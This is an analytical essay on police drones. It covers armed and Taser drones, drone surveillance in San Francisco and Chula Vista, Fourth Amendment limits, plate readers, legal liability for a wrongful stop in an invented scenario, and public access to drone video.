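The company's best argument is that drones already in the building could reach a gunman while he is still shooting. One of its officials told WSVN that school shootings typically last 120 seconds, so they are often over before police arrive in numbers. EFF replies that the public demonstrations mostly involve crashing drones into stationary mannequins. A real gunman might fire at a drone and hit children running away behind it, much as the man in Hyannis missed a robot and hit a pool. A fair test would include a moving actor with a paint-marking gun, smoke and crowds, and would count the people hit behind the drone.

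### A magnet in a garage

In June 2026, Sacramento County sheriff's deputies used a drone to disarm a wanted parolee, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. They had surrounded the house where he was hiding. He had reportedly been seen with a gun and wasn't answering negotiators. A drone found him motionless in a dark corner of the garage, holding a large knife. Deputies couldn't tell whether he was playing dead or waiting to attack. They taped a magnet made for recovering vehicles to a drone, and the pilot flew it to within inches of the man's hand, where the magnet pulled the knife away.

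The sheriff's office called this a national first. The drone was a $999 hobbyist model (DroneXL, 2026). But the man was "apparently unconscious" (Bindman, *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*), so the case doesn't show that a drone could disarm someone who was resisting. A man who was awake could have pulled back or cut himself on the knife as it moved.

NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) reports that taking the knife showed that the man was in an altered state of consciousness and was not setting an ambush. Deputies then sent in a robot dog to clear debris and a live dog to seize him, and the live dog bit him. The deputies may still have worried about the gun, but the police's usual method injured him even after the drone had removed the most visible threat.

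Officers in both Dallas and Sacramento improvised with equipment they already had. A policy against buying armed robots would have prevented neither operation, because nobody bought the robot or the drone as a weapon. A rule that covers such cases has to specify what officers may attach to a machine and what they may do to a person with it.

### When no officer is in danger

Police Magazine quotes Smith as arguing that the Taser drone is "far safer than sending an armed human being into a volatile setting". Like a scouting drone, an armed one gives officers distance and so time to talk. If talking fails, it can also use a weapon that seldom kills, and if it misses, the pilot can try again without anyone having to fire a gun.

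This works only in some encounters. Many police shootings start within seconds of officers arriving, before a drone could get within range. In a siege there is time to bring in a drone, but police can often wait instead of using it. The drone would help most in cases between these two, such as when a suicidal man with a knife is walking towards a busy road.

**It may make force too easy.** Evidence from ordinary Tasers gives this worry some support. After Chicago's police got Tasers, their use of force rose by 10 percent overall and they fired their guns no less often, according to a study that Friedman and colleagues describe. Force fell again after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, officers used force 23 percent more often on shifts that included colleagues with Tasers, though more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for them. In a Las Vegas training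 exercise, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force. Friedman and colleagues caution that these officers were in no danger and might behave differently on the street. But the lack of danger makes the exercise more relevant to drones, because a remote pilot isn't in danger either.

Suppose Taser drones lead a police department to use force 100 more times a year. If one Taser use in 1,000 and half of all police shootings are fatal (both rates are invented), the extra uses would kill one person every ten years on average. Replacing one shooting every five years would prevent as many deaths. Counting only deaths, then, the lower threshold for using force matters much less than whether the drones replace any shootings. If they replace none, as in Chicago, they hurt 100 more people a year without saving any lives.

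Supporters can also argue that a drone is easier to control than a weapon on an officer's belt, because it can record everything and stay locked until a supervisor approves. That addresses the worry about one impulsive officer, but it responds less fully to the ethics board's majority, who doubted the supervisors too. Friedman and colleagues also cite concerns from research on military drones that operators will see people as figures on a screen, and that nobody will feel fully responsible when a team makes the decision. Adding a supervisor could weaken that sense of responsibility further unless one named person has to answer for each shot.

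**The pilot may see too little.** A camera shows a narrow picture, and a pilot can mistake a phone for a gun. But a drone can go closer than a sensible officer would, and its pilot can look for longer. The Sacramento deputies misjudged the man from a distance and realized their mistake only by getting within inches of him. The ethics board's rule that the operator should be at the scene would let the operator see both the scene and the camera picture, but the pilots of the school drones could not follow it because they were hundreds of miles away in Austin.

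US courts judge police force partly by what an officer at the scene could reasonably fear. Someone steering a robot from another room has much less to fear and cannot claim self-defence, so Friedman and colleagues suggest that departments may have to rewrite their use-of-force rules for remote weapons.

Police may also use force to protect others. In Dallas the gunman had killed five officers and was still armed, and officers were still near him. But if they could have pulled back and kept him contained, the robot was protecting people who did not need to be there. A robot that could carry explosives to him could perhaps have carried tear gas instead. Brown's defenders can answer that gas might have failed, leaving him able to shoot again, and that nobody had a tested alternative ready that night. That is a good reason to prepare less deadly equipment for robots before the next siege, rather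 than plan to use explosives again.

A sensible rule for remote force would therefore be narrower than the rule for an officer facing the same person. The pilot should use force only to protect someone who can't be moved out of danger, including the person it is used on. The man with a knife near the busy road might qualify, but a man sitting alone in a garage would not. Children trapped with a gunman are the clearest case, so the self-defence objection hardly applies to the school drones. Practical doubts remain, because a pilot in Austin might not be able to pick out the right person in a smoky corridor, and pepper spray might not stop him.

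## Does cheap tracking widen policing?

Even an unarmed drone can lead to more force if it brings officers to people they would once have left alone. The danger of chases and the expense of helicopters once discouraged police from following people over minor offences, but a drone avoids both. Each extra stop is another chance for someone to panic, resist or reach for something that looks like a gun.

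A police drone flight costs Chula Vista little. The Berkeley law centre's report, which the Berkeley Police Accountability Board published in March 2026, puts the cost of pilots for the city's four launch sites at about $400,000 a year. At the department's 2021 rate of about 400 flights a month, that comes to about $80 a flight. The pilots are paid whether or not they fly, so an extra flight costs the city almost nothing.

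Drones also let police cancel some patrol cars, so whether they widen policing overall depends on what a department does with them.

### What San Francisco's drones do

San Francisco's police began flying drones in May 2024, after 54 percent of voters approved a measure that let the department expand its technology. They made eight flights that month and 169 in May 2025, according to a San Francisco Chronicle analysis in Government Technology's *San Francisco Police Used Drones Nearly 1,400 Times Since 2024* (2025). By February 2026 they were making more than 600 a month, according to *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026).

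Drones can't have replaced chases on that scale, because the city had only 156 chases in 2025. Most of the flights probably followed nobody, but if one in 20 followed a fleeing person, that would be about 360 a year, more than twice the number of chases. The city's flight log doesn't show which flights followed someone who was fleeing.

In February, Maftah presented slides for the Berkeley centre stating that 78 percent of San Francisco's drone missions were for property crimes. The slides gave no calculation, and the centre left the figure out of its written report a month later. The figure may depend on how the centre counted robbery, which is a common reason for flights and which police class as a violent crime. Of the first 13 flights in the San Francisco Police Department's log for March 2025, six were for burglaries or stolen vehicles, and two of those six went to the same burglary.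 Thirteen flights are too few to establish the share. A safer claim is Melendez and Myers's finding that stolen vehicles are the most common reason for a flight.

The log has since become less useful. Officers used to describe each flight's purpose in their own words, but since September 2025 they have chosen from four broad codes, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Police Department Drone Flight Logs*. In the copy of the log in AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA*, "Criminal investigation" now covers vandalism, a well-being check, a traffic citation and a protest in Chinatown. A second column describes the incident for most flights, so researchers can still work out some of the reasons. The bigger problem is that most flights since February are probably missing from this copy, which lists only 47 from March to June 2026, while Melendez and Myers were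 still reporting more than 600 a month in May.

Police reply that property crime matters to residents. Evan Sernoffsky, a department spokesman, told the Chronicle that car thefts, burglaries and robberies are serious crimes that happen more often than murders or rapes. He described a March 2025 case in which a man on a scooter snatched a woman's phone. Police used private security cameras to find him, and a drone filmed him selling the phone. Officers arrested him and the buyer, and the woman had her phone back within an hour. Without the drone, the thief might well have got away. Wider policing worked well in this case, and the 2024 vote suggests that many residents want more of it.

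So it matters which people the police now follow. Using a drone to follow a phone thief is easier to justify than using one to follow a driver with an expired registration, though both add a stop that might not have happened otherwise.

The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco PD Flight Dashboard* also says that its DFR flights answer emergency calls and are not used to "proactively seek wrongdoing". In the summer of 2024, the department's drones spent more than five hours over the Pride celebrations, more than five over a skateboarding event, and over an hour on each of three flights at a music festival. The department had not yet begun launching from fixed sites, so those flights don't contradict its promise about DFR. But the log doesn't explain why police needed to watch those crowds for so long, and the department said only that the flights supported officers on the ground.

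### Whose streets the drones fly over

San Francisco's drones fly mostly over the Tenderloin, the Mission and South of Market. The Berkeley centre notes that these areas have some of the city's highest concentrations of low-income and minority residents. Its map shows that flights also cluster where more Black residents live, but the centre says this doesn't establish a cause. A department that sent drones wherever people reported robberies could produce the same map. To test whether calls explain the pattern, researchers would have to compare flights with calls of the same type in each neighbourhood.

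Chula Vista has had the same argument. WIRED magazine analysed about 10,000 of its flights from July 2021 to September 2023 and found that the routes put poorer residents in hundreds of hours of footage. WIRED could not link roughly 10 percent of the flights to a specific call, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). The police department replied that its drones respond to 911 calls and don't look for suspicious activity at random. The western part of the city has about 30 percent of the land but about 70 percent of the urgent calls, according to the department's *Drone Program*.

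That is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't reduce the exposure. If flights followed urgent calls, each square mile in the west would get (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times as many flights as each square mile elsewhere. A resident's chance of having a drone overhead depends on flights per square mile, regardless of how many people live there. People who live between a launch site and a busy street also appear in footage from flights that have nothing to do with them.

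The claim that the drones answer calls from the public also needs qualifying. The Berkeley centre says officers initiated 66 percent of Chula Vista's drone flights. That could fit with WIRED's one in ten figure if many of the flights supported stops that officers had started and then logged as calls. An analysis that Lipton cites found that many flights also go to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. A noise complaint that might once have waited an hour, or had no response, can now bring a police camera within minutes.

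### Do the extra flights solve more crimes?

Some residents might accept more tracking if it helped police solve more crimes. The Berkeley centre tested this by checking whether San Francisco's clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, improved faster as drones became common. For each type of crime, it subtracted the improvement from 2023 to 2024 from the improvement from 2024 to 2025. Improvement sped up by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the crimes with many drone flights (robbery, assault and burglary) and 5.9 points for those with few (rape, arson and larceny).

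This looks bad for drones, but it depends on arson, whose clearance rate jumped from 9.2 to 27.1 percent in one year. Arson is a rare crime, so a few solved cases can move its rate a long way. Without it, the comparison reverses:

| Version of the comparison | Many flights | Few flights |
|---|---|---|
| As the centre published it | +0.6 | +5.9 |
| Without arson | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Without arson, and with larceny counted among crimes with many flights | −0.4 | +1.7 |

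The last row is included because larceny may be in the wrong group. The FBI counts theft from cars as larceny, and Melendez and Myers list car break-ins among the five most common reasons for flights. If San Francisco's figures follow the FBI's categories, larceny belongs with the crimes that prompt many flights, and the comparison is again unfavorable to the drones.

Maftah's slides mentioned that arson drove the result but still listed the comparison among the reasons to reject the programme. The written report printed the same averages without mentioning arson's effect, though it stated that the comparison could not show causes. Neither version included vehicle theft, the most common reason for a flight and the obvious place to look for a benefit.

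These numbers therefore don't show whether drones help solve crimes, with or without arson. The centre's more modest finding, that nobody has shown drones to improve clearance rates, still holds.

Sernoffsky told the Chronicle that drones were directly contributing to the city's fall in crime, which was 26 percent lower in 2025 than in the same part of 2024. Drones may have helped, but car break-ins in June 2024 were already 72 percent lower than a year earlier (City of San Francisco, 2024). The department had bought its first six drones only the month before, so something else must have caused most of that drop.

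### What the Constitution allows from the air

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but watching someone is not always a search. When it isn't, police need neither a warrant nor suspicion. The courts have drawn the line in several steps.

In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed police to look into a fenced backyard from a plane at 1,000 feet without a warrant. Three years later, in *Florida v. Riley*, it allowed them to look through gaps in a greenhouse roof from a helicopter at 400 feet. The legal case for filming a car on a public street from a drone is even stronger, because anyone on the pavement could see the car too.

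**Sensors aimed at homes.** In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court ruled that police searched a house when they used a thermal camera to detect heat inside it. A remote pilot may therefore follow someone down a dark street with a thermal camera, but would probably need a warrant or an emergency to point it at the house he runs into.

Property owners have some rights in the air just above their land, under a 1946 case about military planes that flew low over a farm. Lower courts are still working out how this applies to drones. *The Legal Issues Flying Around the Evolving Drone Market* (Law360, 2023) reports that in *Dircks v. Indiana Department of Child Services*, a federal court said there were "no bright-line rules" for drones and let a family's claim over a drone flight above their home go forward. The court treated the flight's violation of federal and state rules as relevant but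 not decisive.

Residents can find it hard to prove such a claim. Criminal Legal News' *Modern Drone Surveillance* describes a woman named Meyer who sued over a county's drone flights above her property and lost at the first stage. She knew about the flights but had no records of their times, heights or equipment. The county had most of that information, but plaintiffs usually can't get it until their case has passed that first stage.

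In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car that carried it to a cabin. The Supreme Court said this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car make that trip. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records. This time the Court ruled that getting even seven days of such records was a search that ordinarily requires a warrant. It did not say whether getting fewer days would also be a search.

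In 2020 a contractor's planes photographed about 90 percent of Baltimore once a second during daylight for the city's police. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could trace a dot backwards and forwards in time from a crime scene. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled 8–7 that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by using the pictures without a warrant. The planes could not follow people overnight, but the court thought police could fill the gaps with other records, such as data from license plate readers.

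### Where a pursuit ends and tracking begins

Following a stolen car for ten minutes closely resembles the tracking in *Knotts*. The pilot watches one trip on public roads as it happens, and police learn little about the rest of the driver's life. That probably remains true if a second drone takes over and the pursuit lasts two hours.

The answer is less clear once the driver has gone home. If officers are about to knock on the door, watching the house for 20 minutes is still part of the pursuit. If police decide to arrest him next week and meanwhile send a drone to see whom he visits, they have begun to build the kind of picture of his life that worried the Court in *Carpenter*. A department could treat a remote following as over when officers arrest the person, lose him, or leave after he goes indoors. It could require a warrant to follow him again for the same offence, except in an emergency.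 No court has drawn the line exactly there, but the rule would be easy to apply.

Stored video raises the same problem as in Baltimore, because police could search footage from old flights for a person nobody was following at the time. San Francisco's drones record far less than the whole city. The flights in its log average about 17 minutes, so 600 a month amount to roughly six hours of flying a day, and each drone sees only a few streets. The risk grows as a department flies more often and keeps the video longer.

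The Constitution therefore does little to stop cheap drones from widening policing. It limits the use of sensors, long-term tracking and perhaps low hovering, but a police pilot may follow a driver across town for no reason. State laws can go further. Nevada generally forbids police to fly drones over private property without a warrant, except in emergencies. The Nevada Globe's *Eyes Over the Valley* (2026) reports that critics call this exception a loophole, and that Las Vegas police flew more than 10,000 drone missions in a year.

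### Plate readers in the air

Licence-plate readers can widen policing even when the drone itself only watches. The City of San Francisco describes a case from August 2024 in which a fixed plate reader flagged a car, a drone followed it without a chase, and officers disabled the car. Remote following worked as it should, but the police response began with a camera alert rather than a call from the public, so the argument that flights answer such calls doesn't cover cases like this one.

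Supporters say that combining drones with plate readers makes policing more precise. Tom Maguire, a San Francisco police commander, says the combination helps officers avoid unnecessary pursuits and stops, according to Skydio's *How DFR is driving San Francisco's drop in auto theft and larceny*. That is plausible, since a pilot can check the car and its driver before anyone pulls it over. Skydio, which sells the drones, also argues in *Privacy, Surveillance, Intelligence, and Transparency in Public Safety Technology* that plate readers and DFR drones are "wildly different" technologies. The difference is shrinking, since Flock Safety's drones can already read plates, and EFF says that feeding other drones' video into a plate-reader network takes very little extra software.

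For now, drones would add few plate records in San Francisco. The city has about 400 fixed plate readers, according to ABC7 News' *SFPD credits surveillance drones with aiding crime decline*. Together they can run for 9,600 hours a day, compared with about six hours of drone flight. But a drone can read plates on streets that have no fixed camera, including the plates of cars parked outside a clinic or a union meeting.

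Other people may see the records too. In November 2025 a Washington state court ruled that data from Flock's cameras are public records, according to the Berkeley centre. Courts may treat a drone's plate readings differently depending on what police keep. If the drone reads only the plate of the car it is following, police learn about one trip, as they did in *Knotts*. If it also stores the plate of every car it passes, each flight adds to police records on drivers nobody suspects, and the case for requiring a warrant to search those records gets stronger.

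## Who answers when a machine-led pursuit does harm

Plate readers sometimes lead police to the wrong car. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) counts at least 27 such cases since 2018, all involving fixed cameras, and the institute's running list now has 36. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over these cameras. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before noticing the mistake. Machine errors caused about a third of the mistakes, and people caused the rest by entering the wrong data or misreading the system's output.

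Nobody keeps a similar count for drones. The lawsuits over government drones that Karp lists concern records and privacy. In Sonoma County, California, for example, residents sued over code-enforcement drones, and one woman learned that a drone had photographed her outdoor bathtub. None of the listed cases involves an injury or a wrongful stop, so this section uses an invented one.

### One wrong stop

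A gunshot detector registers a firework as a gunshot one summer evening, and its signal launches a police drone. The dispatcher tells officers that someone has fired shots. The remote pilot, who is also supervising another drone, sees a grey SUV leaving the area and marks it for the tracking software. Three minutes later the SUV passes under a freeway in slow traffic, and the software starts following another grey SUV of the same model. Its match score drops from 0.94 to 0.61, but the screen shows the same green box. The pilot glances back and radios that she still has the shooter's car. A sergeant approves a high-risk stop. Officers draw their guns, make a couple and their two children lie on the road, and break the father's wrist while handcuffing him. Somebody checks the plate eleven minutes later.

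| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker | How often fireworks set off the detector | Had a person listen to the sound before the launch |
| Dispatcher | Nobody had phoned to report a shooting | Said "a loud bang" instead of "shots" |
| Remote pilot | She had not watched the car come out from under the freeway | Told officers she might have lost it |
| Sergeant | Only what the pilot told him | Asked for the plate number |
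| Officers | The SUV was driving normally, with its plate in view | Checked the plate before the stop |
| Police chief | Pilots often watched two drones at once | Given each pursuit its own pilot |
| City council | Nobody had tested the tracker in slow traffic | Made a test a condition of purchase |
| Drone maker | Low match scores often meant a target switch | Made the box change colour when the score fell |

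Better tracking alone would not have protected everyone, because the driver of the first SUV was also innocent. Without the switch, officers would have pointed their guns at him instead.

### Suing the officers

The family can sue the officers under Section 1983, a federal law that covers violations of constitutional rights by state and local officials. The officers would claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier rulings had clearly established that such conduct was illegal. A family can therefore prove that a stop violated the Fourth Amendment and still lose.

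In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to police officers who had stopped a family's limousine because they wrongly suspected it was stolen. A sergeant saw Hasmik Chinaryan driving a black Suburban limousine close to where police had traced a stolen one. Her plate number belonged to a Dodge Ram because the state had issued her husband the wrong plates. The sergeant followed her for about ten minutes, during which she broke no traffic laws, and called in a helicopter and about a dozen officers. They ordered her at gunpoint to lie face down on the street and handcuffed her, her teenage daughter and a friend. The court relied on its rulings from 1996 and 2014, which had already established that police can be liable for a stop like this when they merely suspect that a car is stolen.

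The Ninth Circuit's 2014 ruling in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* involved a chain of mistakes much like the one in the invented case. A plate reader took a blurry picture in the dark. The officer operating it radioed the wrong number without checking the plate, and dispatch matched that number to a stolen car, according to Computerworld's *License reader lawsuit can be heard, appeals court rules*. A sergeant then stopped Denise Green without reading her plate either, and officers held her on her knees at gunpoint.

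The invented family would have a harder case than Chinaryan because the pilot had reported a shooter. The Ninth Circuit noted that Chinaryan's stop did not closely follow a violent crime, and a reported shooter is a much stronger reason to draw guns than a missing car. The Ninth Circuit's rulings also bind courts in only nine western states.

The officers could add that they had trusted the pilot. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a stop based on another department's wanted flyer is illegal if that department had no good reason to suspect the person. But it also said that officers who relied on the flyer may have a good-faith defence if sued. By the same logic, the stop of the family could be illegal even if none of the officers who made it had to pay damages.

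### What *Barnes v. Felix* changed

Suppose the father had reached for his phone and an officer had shot him. Until 2025, some federal courts would have asked only whether the officer was in danger at the moment he fired. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, the officer jumped onto the car's doorsill and fired two seconds later, killing him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds. The Court ruled unanimously that judges must consider all the relevant events, and that the inquiry "has no time limit".

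In the family's case, a court could now consider that the SUV had been driving normally and that nobody had checked its plate. But courts judge an officer by the facts he knew, and nobody had told this officer about the target switch. Considering these earlier events could even help him, because a pilot's report of a shooter makes a sudden movement look more threatening.

The officer near Houston may have created the danger himself by jumping onto the car, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether that counts against an officer. If lower courts decide that it does, surrounding a car with guns drawn before checking it could become a reason to hold officers liable for what follows.

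### Suing the pilot and the sergeant

The dispatcher, the pilot and the sergeant never touched the family, but the family could still sue them under Section 1983 for setting an illegal stop in motion. The Fourth Amendment, however, allows reasonable mistakes. There seems to be no ruling on how carefully a drone pilot must identify a car, so qualified immunity would probably protect the pilot better than the officers. Qualified immunity favors officials who use new technology, because courts have had no time to establish what is illegal.

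The obstacle is higher if someone gets hurt in a crash. Suppose a patrol car hurrying to catch up with the drone hits a cyclist. The officer was not trying to stop the cyclist, so the Fourth Amendment's rules on seizures do not apply. That leaves the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which the Supreme Court's *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998) made almost useless to people hurt in chases. A deputy had chased a motorcycle through a residential neighbourhood for 75 seconds, at up to 100 miles an hour. At times he was 100 feet behind it, though he needed 650 feet to stop at that speed. The motorcycle tipped over, and his car killed the passenger, 16-year-old Philip Lewis. The Court ruled that Lewis's parents had to show that the deputy meant to do harm unrelated to making an arrest, and that even reckless indifference to life was not enough.

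The Court's reasoning applies poorly to a remote pilot. It required intent to harm because the deputy had to decide in an instant, and it contrasted him with prison officials, who can make "unhurried judgments" about the care of inmates and may be liable for deliberate indifference. A pilot who has followed a car for 20 minutes, with a sergeant on the radio, has more in common with the prison official. The cyclist's lawyer could therefore argue that deliberate indifference should be enough. The same question came up in a case that reached the Tenth Circuit, where a deputy argued that the people suing him had to prove intent to harm, and they replied that his deliberate indifference was enough.

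State negligence law sets an easier test, which is whether someone failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury as a result. But many states protect police from claims over chases, according to Prison Legal News' *High Speed Police Chase Requires Intent to Harm for Liability*. In the Lewis case, a California law shielded the deputy from the parents' state claims because it grants immunity for injuries caused by driving an "authorized emergency vehicle" in pursuit of a suspect.

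A remote pilot doesn't drive an emergency vehicle, and a broken wrist from handcuffing isn't a driving injury. Unless another immunity applied, the family could have a better negligence claim against the pilot than the Lewis family had against the deputy. Police may therefore lose some legal protection when they follow people remotely instead of chasing them, even if fewer people get hurt.

### Suing the city

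A city is not liable under Section 1983 just because it employs someone who violated a person's rights. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), plaintiffs have had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count as a policy, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the danger. A police chief is personally liable only for what he or she did or failed to do. In the Chinaryan case, a jury found that Los Angeles was not liable for how it had trained its officers. The Ninth Circuit upheld that verdict but in the same decision revived the claims against the officers.

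The invented city let one pilot watch two drones and bought a tracker that nobody had tested in slow traffic. A single bad stop would rarely prove deliberate indifference to the risk. The family would have a much stronger case if the department's logs showed that the tracker had switched targets five times before and the department hadn't changed its practice. Departments therefore have an incentive not to record switches, because doing so makes them easier to sue.

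Cities usually pay even when only their officers lose a lawsuit. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money people recovered in civil rights suits against police. The amounts vary widely. In 2023, Detroit police used plate readers to look for a Dodge Charger from a drive-by shooting. At least ten officers went to Isoke Robinson's home because she drove a Charger, although no plate number matched, and they put her toddler in a patrol car. The city paid her $35,000, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘Wouldn’t Stop Crying’* (2025). Aurora, Colorado, paid $1.9 million to settle with a family whom police had held at gunpoint in 2020 after a plate-reader error. The Berkeley law centre's estimate for Chula Vista implies that pilots for one launch site cost roughly $100,000 a year. At that rate, a city would spend less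 by paying $35,000 every year than by hiring another pilot, but not if it had to make a payment like Aurora's.

### Suing the makers

Product liability law lets injured people sue a manufacturer over a dangerous design or a missing warning, even if they didn't buy the product. The family would argue that the drone's screen hid the falling match score and that a warning colour would have cost almost nothing.

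The maker would reply that the officers caused the injury by failing to check the plate. That defence is weaker if the maker could foresee that police would trust the green box. Skydio, for example, has told cities that its drones let police lock on and never lose sight. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. A drone with built-in tracking software probably qualifies because it is a physical object. A gunshot detector that a city rents by subscription looks more like a service, so its maker is harder to hold liable.

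The Kenwood High School students' lawsuit against Omnilert and the county may show how courts handle such claims. Omnilert can blame the school's staff for not passing on the alert's cancellation, much as a drone maker would point to a license plate that nobody checked.

### Is nobody to blame, or only the pilot?

The law decides who pays, but people can still disagree about who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can hold people responsible for a machine only if they could control it and predict what it would do. Machines that learn may behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could have foreseen, and in those cases, he argued, nobody is responsible.

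Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a fully autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared, he argues, it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not predict the weapon's choice, or the commander, who did not make it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

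This gap is small in the invented case. The software picked the wrong car, but people chose to launch the drone in response to a sound nobody had checked, to report the car with certainty, and to draw guns. Sparrow's argument would apply much better to a police robot that decided for itself when to fire a Taser.

Matthias's condition also seems too strict. A dog's owner can't predict whom the dog will bite, but he knows that dogs bite and is responsible if he lets it run loose. The drone maker could not have predicted that its drone would switch targets under that freeway, but it knew that switches happen in slow traffic and chose to hide the score.

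Still, an error could get through even if everyone had behaved well. The maker might have tested the tracker and shown a warning, and the officers might have checked the plate, but a clerk had wrongly listed it as stolen. Nobody seems to be to blame for that stop, and the city can still compensate the family. Sparrow's supporters could answer that money isn't enough when the state has pointed guns at children, and that somebody has to explain the decision and be able to change what happens next. A city can meet that demand by naming someone in advance to do this, whether or not that person is at fault.

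Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system that the operator barely controlled. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and they received much of the blame.

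The green box misled the pilot in the same way. An investigator could truthfully write that she failed to notice the switch, but the chief had given her two drones to watch, and the maker had hidden the clue she needed. If the department disciplined her and changed nothing else, the next pilot would probably make the same mistake.

But the pilot did control what she said. She told officers that she still had the car when she had not watched it come out from under the freeway, and she could have admitted that without better software. Elish's argument is a reason to reduce her share of the blame, but not to remove it entirely.

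A department could estimate that share by showing the recording to 20 other trained pilots who are also watching a second drone. If 15 of them miss the switch, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen and set the workload. If only two miss it, the pilot was careless. Safety investigators call this a substitution test.

### Would the rules for chases work for a drone?

For machine-led pursuits, departments could copy the way the Police Executive Research Forum divides responsibility for car chases. A supervisor must approve and manage the chase, anyone involved can call it off, and a board reviews what happened.

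A supervisor's approval is only useful if it is independent, and the invented sergeant knew only what the pilot told him. Suppose the pilot, the sergeant and the officers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing that they have the wrong car. If they check independently, all three miss the error one time in eight. If the sergeant and the officers simply trust the pilot, all three miss it half the time. The sergeant therefore needs to ask for something the pilot has not assumed, such as the plate number or when the car last went out of view.

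A member of PERF's working group observed that supervisors sometimes stay silent during a chase because they fear liability or don't want to look weak by ending it. Section 1983 gives them another reason to stay silent, since a family may have fewer grounds to sue if the supervisor approved nothing. PERF suggests that dispatchers automatically call a silent supervisor, and find another if there is no answer. In a drone programme, the software could contact a named supervisor and log the reply.

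The rule that anyone can call off a chase works less well when police follow a car remotely. The officers are several streets back and may see neither the car nor the traffic around it, so they may have no reason to object until they pull up behind the car and can read its plate. Departments should require officers to check the plate and let any officer cancel the stop based on the result.

Review boards should work better for drone pursuits than for car chases, because a drone films the whole pursuit. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) recommends that a supervisor who did not manage the chase review it first. A board would then study a small share of chases as "sentinel events", a method from industry, aviation and medicine that looks for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. For a drone pursuit, the board could replay the video and find the frame in which the tracker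 switched from one car to another, if the city's contract requires the maker to hand over the tracker's match scores.

The board should also look for cases where a drone switched targets but nobody was hurt. New Orleans did something similar to find chases that officers never reported. It searched its dispatch records and found 245 traffic stops that officers had started themselves and closed without taking any action, then kept the 98 that lasted more than a minute for review. A drone programme could search its flight logs for match scores that fell sharply after a gap, and check whether the pilot had noticed.

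A review that blames nobody may not satisfy the family, and staff may speak less openly if the family's lawyer can read what they said. PERF recommends keeping reviews separate from discipline. The department could keep the interviews confidential and still give the family the video and a timeline.

### Getting the video

The family can't use any of these legal routes unless they find out that the tracker switched to following their car. Officers might tell them only that their SUV matched a description.

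The main ruling on access to police drone video comes from Chula Vista. In 2021 Arturo Castañares, who publishes the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, asked for a month of the police department's drone videos, leaving out any that were part of current investigations. The city refused to release any, arguing that every response to a 911 call is an investigation. The California Court of Appeal's *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023) rejected that argument and sorted the videos into three categories:

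- Videos in an investigation file are exempt from release.
- Videos of flights that checked for a crime but led to no file are also exempt.
- Videos of flights that only found out what help was needed, such as for a stranded motorist or a mountain lion, are not exempt as investigation records. A city can still withhold them if the case for secrecy, including privacy and the cost of editing, clearly outweighs the public's interest.

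The city put 298 videos in the first category, 57 in the second and seven in the third. A judge watched the 37 disputed videos and ordered the city to release 25, including 18 from the second category, so the city had mislabelled nearly a third of that category. The state Supreme Court turned down a last appeal in August 2025, and a judge ordered the city to pay $499,114 in legal fees and costs, or about $20,000 for each video released. These figures come from *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case* in La Prensa San Diego, the plaintiff's newspaper. Trellis' *Court Orders Release of Police Drone Footage in Landmark California Case* also reports the 25 videos.

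This victory would not help the invented family much. Police sent the drone in their case to investigate a possible shooting, so the video would be exempt from disclosure. The family could probably get the flight data and the department's short report on the flight, both of which Chula Vista gave Castañares. Those would show when and why the drone flew, but not which car it was following. The family could get the video as evidence in a lawsuit, but usually only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

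Chula Vista also argued that editing the videos to protect people's privacy would take too long. It estimated 20 hours of work for each hour of video, or 229 working days for the whole month. But the month's 92 hours of video came from about 370 calls, an average of about 15 minutes each. At that rate, editing one flight for one family would take about five hours.

The video may soon be deleted. In 2026 California's Supreme Court ruled that the state's records law doesn't require agencies to preserve requested records for any set period after an agency claims an exemption, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Karp reports that Minnesota police must delete drone video within seven days unless it is part of an active investigation. Quick deletion protects bystanders, but a family released without charge could lose its best evidence within a week. Departments can avoid this by deleting routine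 video quickly and keeping video of any flight that led to a stop, search or use of force until the deadline for suing has passed.

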